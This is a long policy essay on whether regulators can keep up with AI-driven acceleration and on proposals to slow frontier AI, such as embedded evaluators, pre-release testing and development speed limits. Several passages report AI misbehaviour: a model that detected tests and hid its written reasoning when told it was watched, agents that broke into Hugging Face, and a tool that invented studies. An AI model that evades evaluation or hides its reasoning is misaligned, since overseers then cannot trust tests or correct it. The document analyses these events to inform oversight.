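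To keep up immediately, the office would have to double each examiner's output or hire about as many examiners as it already has. It employed 8,944 in September 2024, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 7.6 percent now leave each year, so the office needs about 680 recruits a year to stay the same size. But long waits would discourage some people from applying, and that alone might stop the backlog from growing.

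A surge of new drugs would probably lead the FDA to hurry reviews or miss deadlines, because it aims to decide on most drugs within 6 to 10 months. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data.

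### Whether applications are rising

So far there is little sign of a surge. New patent applications rose by only 2 percent in the year to September 2025, and the number of AI-enabled drugs in trials rose by about a tenth in the eight months to March 2026. The FDA issued 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, though approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). A surge would be slow to appear in these counts, because a drug that AI designed in 2026 may not reach the FDA for final approval until the 2030s.

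The first signs of a surge should appear when companies ask to begin testing drugs in people. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who runs the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, attributes the demand for these requests to more numerous and more complex drugs, though he doesn't mention AI or give figures. He writes that the system for preparing the requests "cannot meet that demand at scale".

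The clearest pile-up is of AI-written proofs in mathematics, but nobody needs a regulator's permission to publish a proof.

### What drug regulators have changed

The FDA's changes focus on the start of human testing. Before a company tests a new drug in people, it must submit laboratory, manufacturing and animal data. Companies often send more than the agency needs because they fear a refusal. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that clearer manufacturing requirements can save them 6 to 12 months. The agency has also drafted guidance that would cut some animal studies, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

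On 15 September 2026, the FDA formally announced a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Institutions such as university hospitals would help prepare a company's application, and the FDA would review parts of it as they arrived. The institutions would add expert labour that the agency lacks. The partners may also include contract research organisations, whose income comes from drug companies, so the FDA would need to check their advice carefully.

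An FDA voucher scheme that began in July 2025 is meant to shorten the final review of priority drugs from between six and eight months to one or two. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, told The Scientist that the FDA was already the world's fastest drug regulator, and he asked what corners it would cut. Reviewers usually analyse a company's data from scratch so that the company's presentation does not sway them, which takes time. The scheme would save about half a year out of seven or eight years.

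Changes to the trials themselves could save more. Makary said that paperwork and administration take up roughly 45 percent of the time between the first trial phase and the application for approval. Eliminating all of that work would make this period 1.8 times as fast. In 2026 the FDA began a pilot with AstraZeneca and Amgen in which it receives trial data as they come in. The agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, estimated that this could shorten trials by 20 to 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Walsh was promoting the pilot, and it had no results yet.

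The FDA also uses AI for its own work. The share of staff who regularly use generative AI rose from about 1 percent in early 2025 to over 80 percent about a year later. But employees told CNN in 2025 that the agency's tool, Elsa, invented studies. Reviewers who must check everything the tool writes may save little time.

Meanwhile the agency has lost people who know how to judge unusual cases. It cut 3,500 jobs starting in April 2025, according to BioSpace's *Navigating the FDA After the Storm To Advance Drug Candidates* (2026), an opinion piece by a regulatory consultant. By June 2026 it was trying to hire 2,200 people and had secured 600. By then, each of its two main drug-review centres had its sixth head since January 2025. Makary has also left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the turnover has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

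Europe has moved more cautiously. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted its first AI tool for use in trials, which helps doctors read liver biopsies, and in January 2026 it and the FDA published joint principles for using AI in drug development. In 2023 the European Commission proposed cutting the EMA's standard assessment from 210 days to 180, but negotiators did not reach a provisional deal on the wider reform until December 2025. None of these changes in Europe or the United States lets a simulation replace evidence that a drug works in patients.

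### Patents and nuclear reactors

The US patent office has gone further with AI than the drug regulators. Since July 2025 its examiners have had to use AI tools to search for earlier inventions on every application. It is now giving them AI agents for routine work, which its acting patents chief says could cut waits from as long as five years to about one. The lawyer who reports this in The Legal 500's *Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free Option* (2026) doubts that the office will achieve it for all applications.

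By August 2026 the office had cut its backlog to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11 percent since January 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. Squires had expected waits to rise temporarily because examiners were clearing the oldest cases first. But GAO concluded that the office was unlikely to reach its target of under 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer examiners left. The office has given examiners more applications to review and less training, which could drive more of them away. The queue of requests to continue examining applications already reviewed has also grown sharply, partly because the office got through so many new applications, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*.

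President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. That month the commission approved a small reactor design by NuScale after a review of under two years, compared with 41 months for an earlier version. The second review was easier because the designs were similar, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the commission could assess a design unlike any before.

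Licensing also accounts for only part of the delay. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008, received its licences in 2012 and brought the second reactor into service in 2024. An 18-month licensing decision would have saved about two and a half of those sixteen years.

### Technologies that need no approval

Faster approval does not prevent harm from technologies that can cause it without being approved. Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines to explain why defence could fall behind. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

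Design accounted for little of the delay in making a COVID-19 vaccine available. Moderna and its government partners settled on their vaccine's genetic sequence within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. The FDA authorised the vaccine that December, after trials and the start of mass production. By then the world had recorded more than 1.6 million deaths.

Chan and colleagues expect digital threats to be easier to counter, because both attack and defence run at the speed of AI. Hospitals and other organisations that are slow to improve their defences may still fall behind. Chan and colleagues also give reasons the danger might be smaller than they fear, including that AI may excel in narrow fields long before it does so generally, and that it could also speed up safety research.

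One way to stop someone from making a dangerous virus is to catch the order for its genetic material. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group, who say they account for about 80 percent of the market, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but a buyer who wants to avoid checks can try other suppliers.

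Government rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are unsettled. In 2024 the United States announced that laboratories with federal grants would have to buy from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. AI also makes screening harder. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. The software's makers released improvements before the researchers published, but the improved versions still missed a few of the redesigned proteins.

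### Challenges that could arrive together

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a century of technological progress in a decade would bring many such problems at once. They call these problems "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling would strongly affect the value of present and future lives. They also consider the objection that preparing for anything except AI's own safety would be a waste of effort, because nothing else will matter if superintelligent AI turns against people, and it can solve the remaining problems if it is on their side.

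They accept this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for ways to reshape people's preferences, which will probably come late. Other problems can't wait, either because they would arise before AI could help or because the chance to deal with them would pass before then.

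| Challenge | Example | Arises before AI can help | Chance to act closes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with their own goals escape human control | yes | – |
| Destructive technologies | engineered diseases, swarms of tiny armed drones | yes | – |
| Damage to public reasoning | mass persuasion by AI | yes | – |
| Concentrated power | a dictator whose army and officials are loyal machines | yes | yes |
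| Lasting control over values | a regime uses AI to make its ideology permanent | – | yes |
| Competitive pressure | countries cut safety to win a race | – | yes |
| Digital minds | AI systems that may have feelings, and so rights | – | yes |
| Space | one country claims the resources of the solar system | – | yes |

Treaties and elections take years, even with excellent advice from AI. Some bargains are possible only before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power that superintelligence brings to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

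That bargain works only if each country doubts that it will win and trusts the other to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

They note that the last major space treaty has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, as evidence that rules made now could survive into a period of rapid change. A mistake in those rules could last just as long. They also concede that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's major challenges, even with serious effort.

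The challenges may not arrive together, since mass persuasion needs only software and could come much sooner than asteroid mining or drone armies. In a June 2026 preprint, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

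## Proposals to speed up institutions or slow AI down

A government that expects AI to outpace it can try to respond sooner or try to slow AI down. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so officials need to plan ahead and carry out those plans as evidence arrives. They set three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer or constrain an explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one.

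AI can outpace governance because rules change too slowly, a capability spreads before a safeguard works, or harm becomes irreversible. Each proposal in the table would reduce a different kind of lag, and each depends on something outsiders would have to check. The last three proposals would slow AI itself.

| Proposal | Lag it would mainly reduce | What outsiders would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
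| Mandatory reports on AI research automation | slow rules | that the figures match the company's own records |
| Evaluators inside companies | late safeguards | that evaluators can see everything relevant |
| Testing before release | late safeguards | that a model behaves in use as it did in tests |
| Licensed private auditors | late safeguards | that auditors do not depend on the companies' goodwill |
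| Rules that start at a threshold | slow rules | that AI has crossed the threshold |
| AI tools for officials | slow rules | that the advice is accurate and its use lawful |
| Waiting period for new models | irreversible harm | what new models do inside the company |
| Limit on capability growth | all three | how capable unreleased models are |
| International agreement to slow down | all three | what runs in other countries' data centres |

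### Seeing inside the companies

AI companies use their newest models for their own research before releasing them, so they could automate much of that research without anyone outside knowing. Chan and colleagues argue that existing disclosure laws help little because they either cover internal use inadequately or do not specify which figures a company must report. They want standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how the company divides its research spending. The spending figures would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

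Even people who expect AI to change the world slowly have reason to support reporting rules for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic intervention but want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a main goal of AI policy. The weakness is that companies would write the reports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 in addition to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He suspects that a determined company could easily game any reporting rule.

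Embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, could check the figures at their source. American regulators already station inspectors at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Anthropic put the idea into practice much faster than any AI law has come into force. Amodei committed the company to it on 12 September 2026, and 33 days later six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

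Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. These terms did not govern METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace, a separate project in which much of the evidence was redacted.

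"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he adds, get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. thezvi's *AI #197* says that OpenAI has also let in some form of embedded evaluators, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Bank examiners also work for an agency that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can report a danger but cannot make Anthropic act on it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

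### Testing before release

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed regulating the most powerful AI models like new types of aircraft, which a regulator must certify before airlines can carry passengers in them. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a dangerous model or reverse its release. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

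Licensed auditors could bring in expertise that agencies struggle to hire. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor will lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling. Anthropic's draft bill would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent such "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The bill would also require a risk report at least every six months and give companies 15 days to report a serious security incident, while New York gives them 72 hours.

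The comparison with aviation is weakest at testing. An aircraft does not fly differently when an inspector is on board, but according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

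A regulator with the power to block Astra would have faced the same uncertainty, so its decision would have depended largely on who had the burden of proof. An aviation regulator keeps an aircraft on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, and by that standard Astra would have stayed unreleased. If the regulator had to prove danger, Astra would probably have passed.

Testing a model before release also comes too late to address risks that arise earlier, inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had never released. Amodei's later proposals would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

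Officials could abuse the power to block a model. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. The US government's June order against Anthropic, which wasn't based on a published standard, shows how that might happen. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks he names and add protections against political favouritism, but he doesn't specify them. Published test standards and a quick appeal to a court would be obvious choices.

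Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules only companies with large legal teams can satisfy will protect those companies from competition. A computing threshold would spare small developers at first, but the next company to reach the frontier would face the compliance costs just as it became a serious rival.

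### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators could pass a rule early that takes effect only when AI reaches a measured threshold. AI companies already make promises of this kind, known as if-then commitments, to have a certain safeguard in place or stop if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He thinks it is better to start with something imperfect because fully mature risk management could easily take decades.

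Starting legislation before a dangerous capability appears would greatly shorten the delay in regulating it. If a statute takes three years and legislators begin when the capability appears, the capability goes unregulated for three years. If they begin three years earlier, the remaining delay is the time it takes to measure the capability and comply with the law.

The difficulty is choosing a measure that will still work when it is needed. If legislators had tied a rule to a METR time horizon of 40 hours in January 2026, nobody could have said by May whether it applied, because METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Drawing on Anthropic's own safety policy, Amodei writes that the requirements that matter little on a fixed list are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Anthropic's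 draft bill would therefore require a review of its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace computing power with measures of capability. Congress could also fix the duty in the statute and let an agency update the measure.

Another weakness of voluntary triggers is that a company can remove one when it is close to being met, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Karnofsky suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise their commitments, but frequent revision is a good sign only if the commitments get stronger.

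### AI tools for officials

Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI in their own work and to write emergency plans for sudden jumps in AI. AI could read evidence and draft rules quickly, but under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If research and drafting take up a fifth of a three-year legislative process, doing both instantly would save about seven months, while negotiating and voting would take as long as before. An agency that already has legal powers could gain more, because analysis makes up more of its work. Its staff would still have to check the results, since AI can invent evidence. FDA employees found that their agency's AI tool had invented studies.

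AI tools could also make governments too powerful. Seizing power today requires the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, and automation would reduce the number needed. Chan and colleagues therefore want legislatures, courts and citizens to have capable AI as well. Amodei would give anyone who faces legal or regulatory action a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. The FDA and the patent office already use AI every day, but no country has adopted the right Amodei proposes.

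### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text and gives a count of 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one rough count that day, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

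The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, as experts told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do. OpenAI followed this logic in its 2025 safety framework, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An agreement among companies to slow down could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. A government could solve both problems by imposing the same rule on every company and checking that they comply.

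Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, support building the option in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They argue for "low-regret" policies, which would cost little if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter understates the danger. He writes that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like this about it.

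### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond the letter in September and argued that companies should slow down now. His plan has three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes China. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

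He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had not supported a pause in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Current models show such faults, and researchers can study them.

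Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but he expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about AI that improves itself, because a company can use its models to build better ones without releasing any of them. It would also leave outsiders knowing less about the best models.

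The two governments that matter most reacted badly. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The *Global Times* had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to cooperate.

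### Speed limits

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and safety conditions that companies must meet before they advance further. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a new frontier model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it is used to build another.

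If each generation of models doubles the efficiency of AI software and only the wait slows the loop, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, making software 16 times as efficient. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, software becomes about six times as efficient in a year. The wait would therefore prevent a runaway explosion but still allow progress well above today's pace, and progress would be faster still if each generation brought larger gains. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI likewise told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Anthropic's own rule, a 14-day wait with an exemption for safety research, would allow 26 generations a year and so would hardly limit the loop.

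Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period, which would address Yoon's objection directly but needs an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has published the perplexity of its models over several years. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. The measure is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same secret text. But OpenAI takes it after the first stage of training, so it misses everything a company adds later, including much of the recent improvement in reasoning and tool use, and a company could obey a limit on perplexity and still speed up.

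Checking what other countries are doing is harder. Data centres for the largest models use so much electricity that governments can usually find them, whereas a copied model file is harder to find. But nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. Inspectors would need records of what the chips computed, and each country would fear that inspectors might steal its secrets. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop these checks before they need them, along with ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. The United States and China have agreed to exchange information about AI incidents, but neither has agreed to inspections.

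Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI centre, thinks companies should probably slow down immediately. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto. Racing ahead would carry a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover, according to the summary of Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. His proposals include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Slowing now would give governments time to develop the security and oversight they will need to stop AI development later, when stopping may matter more.

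The coin flip is an expert's judgement, not a calculation. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues partly by analogy, saying that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade and that AI research could be next. He concedes that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, and a call to slow down hardly serves OpenAI's commercial interest.

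### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The nearer those capabilities are, the more companies must slow down to gain that time. If AI would reach them in one year at full speed, companies would have to halve their pace to gain a year, and cut it to a third to gain two. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Nearly nine six-week delays would add up to a year.

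Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. If so, an American slowdown that gained a year or two would use up the whole lead, unless China also slowed down or lacked the chips to catch up. Amodei ties his plan to export controls for this reason, and the risk of losing the lead is the greatest weakness of any plan that only American companies follow.

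Past response times suggest what governments could do with extra time. California proposed, passed and enforced SB 53 within a year, and American agencies designed a testing framework within two months of being ordered to. So in a year, governments could produce test standards, a reporting rule and larger teams of embedded evaluators. Two years might be enough for a federal law if Congress acted at once, since most duties in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage. But even narrow rules can miss their deadlines. Trump ordered a policy on screening synthetic DNA within 90 days, but it was in place only about 18 months after his order, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

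A treaty with inspections would probably take too long, since even the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took 13 years. Extra time also helps only if governments use it, and Congress passed no law on advanced models in the eight months after the Mythos announcement. Amodei wants the time mainly for safety research, which companies can start without waiting for Congress.

### The case against slowing down

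Each year of delay in developing AI may lead to deaths that could have been prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so if more advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, a year's delay would lead to about three million more deaths. But lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation. On these made-up figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.04 percentage points.

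That is a small number, but the delay could also raise the risk by giving the lead to a less careful developer, in which case no reduction in risk would offset the lost lives. The estimate of deaths may also be too high, because scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and most of a drug's development time goes on trials that a better model would not shorten. Fist and Khan suggest that good preparation might even let AI advance and spread faster than it does today.

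Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer making society more resilient to attacks and accidents. Resilience helps whether AI arrives quickly or slowly, but it does less against irreversible harm.

Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks that an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible. Many companies and countries want better AI, so a ban in one place could move the work elsewhere. When he introduced Fist and Khan's article on his blog, Smith saw a substantial chance that AI would kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. If he is right that nobody can prevent an explosion, spending on vaccines and better security will do more good than trying to slow AI down. But few organisations can train the most advanced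 models today, and they depend on a small number of chip makers, so a government could still obstruct the work.

The American government does not want to slow AI down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips used for AI, has long rejected Amodei's view of its dangers. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to make it safe was to develop it openly. He has an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, which would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. He also has unusual political protection. According to thezvi, the stock market fell so far in November 2026 that Trump intervened to reinstate him as chief executive. Because Trump watches the market so closely, he is unlikely to approve a law that would cut the AI industry's spending.

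### Calls for a ban

Other critics think that pacing is far too weak. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared pacing to easing off the accelerator, instead of braking, while driving towards a cliff. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, had already objected to Amodei's June proposals, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its release.

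Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become, so judging models one at a time could give dangerous companies a stamp of approval. This is a strong objection to current tests, especially since Astra could often recognise them. But a ban on "superintelligent" AI would also need a test to decide when a model is about to become superintelligent. AI is already better than most people at mathematics but worse at much ordinary work, so superintelligence would be hard to define in a statute. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to enforce, but companies could keep improving their existing models, and the limit would soon need revising.

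Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says he will make a strong federal law one of his priorities, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company had supported was an October industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Anthropic can answer him by publicly backing a bill that contains Amodei's five elements.

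As of early December, US law did not limit the pace of AI development or require testing before release. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, but the assessment mainly concerns the content the services produce. Anthropic had done more than its rivals to slow down. Besides the 14-day wait and the delayed training, it had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.
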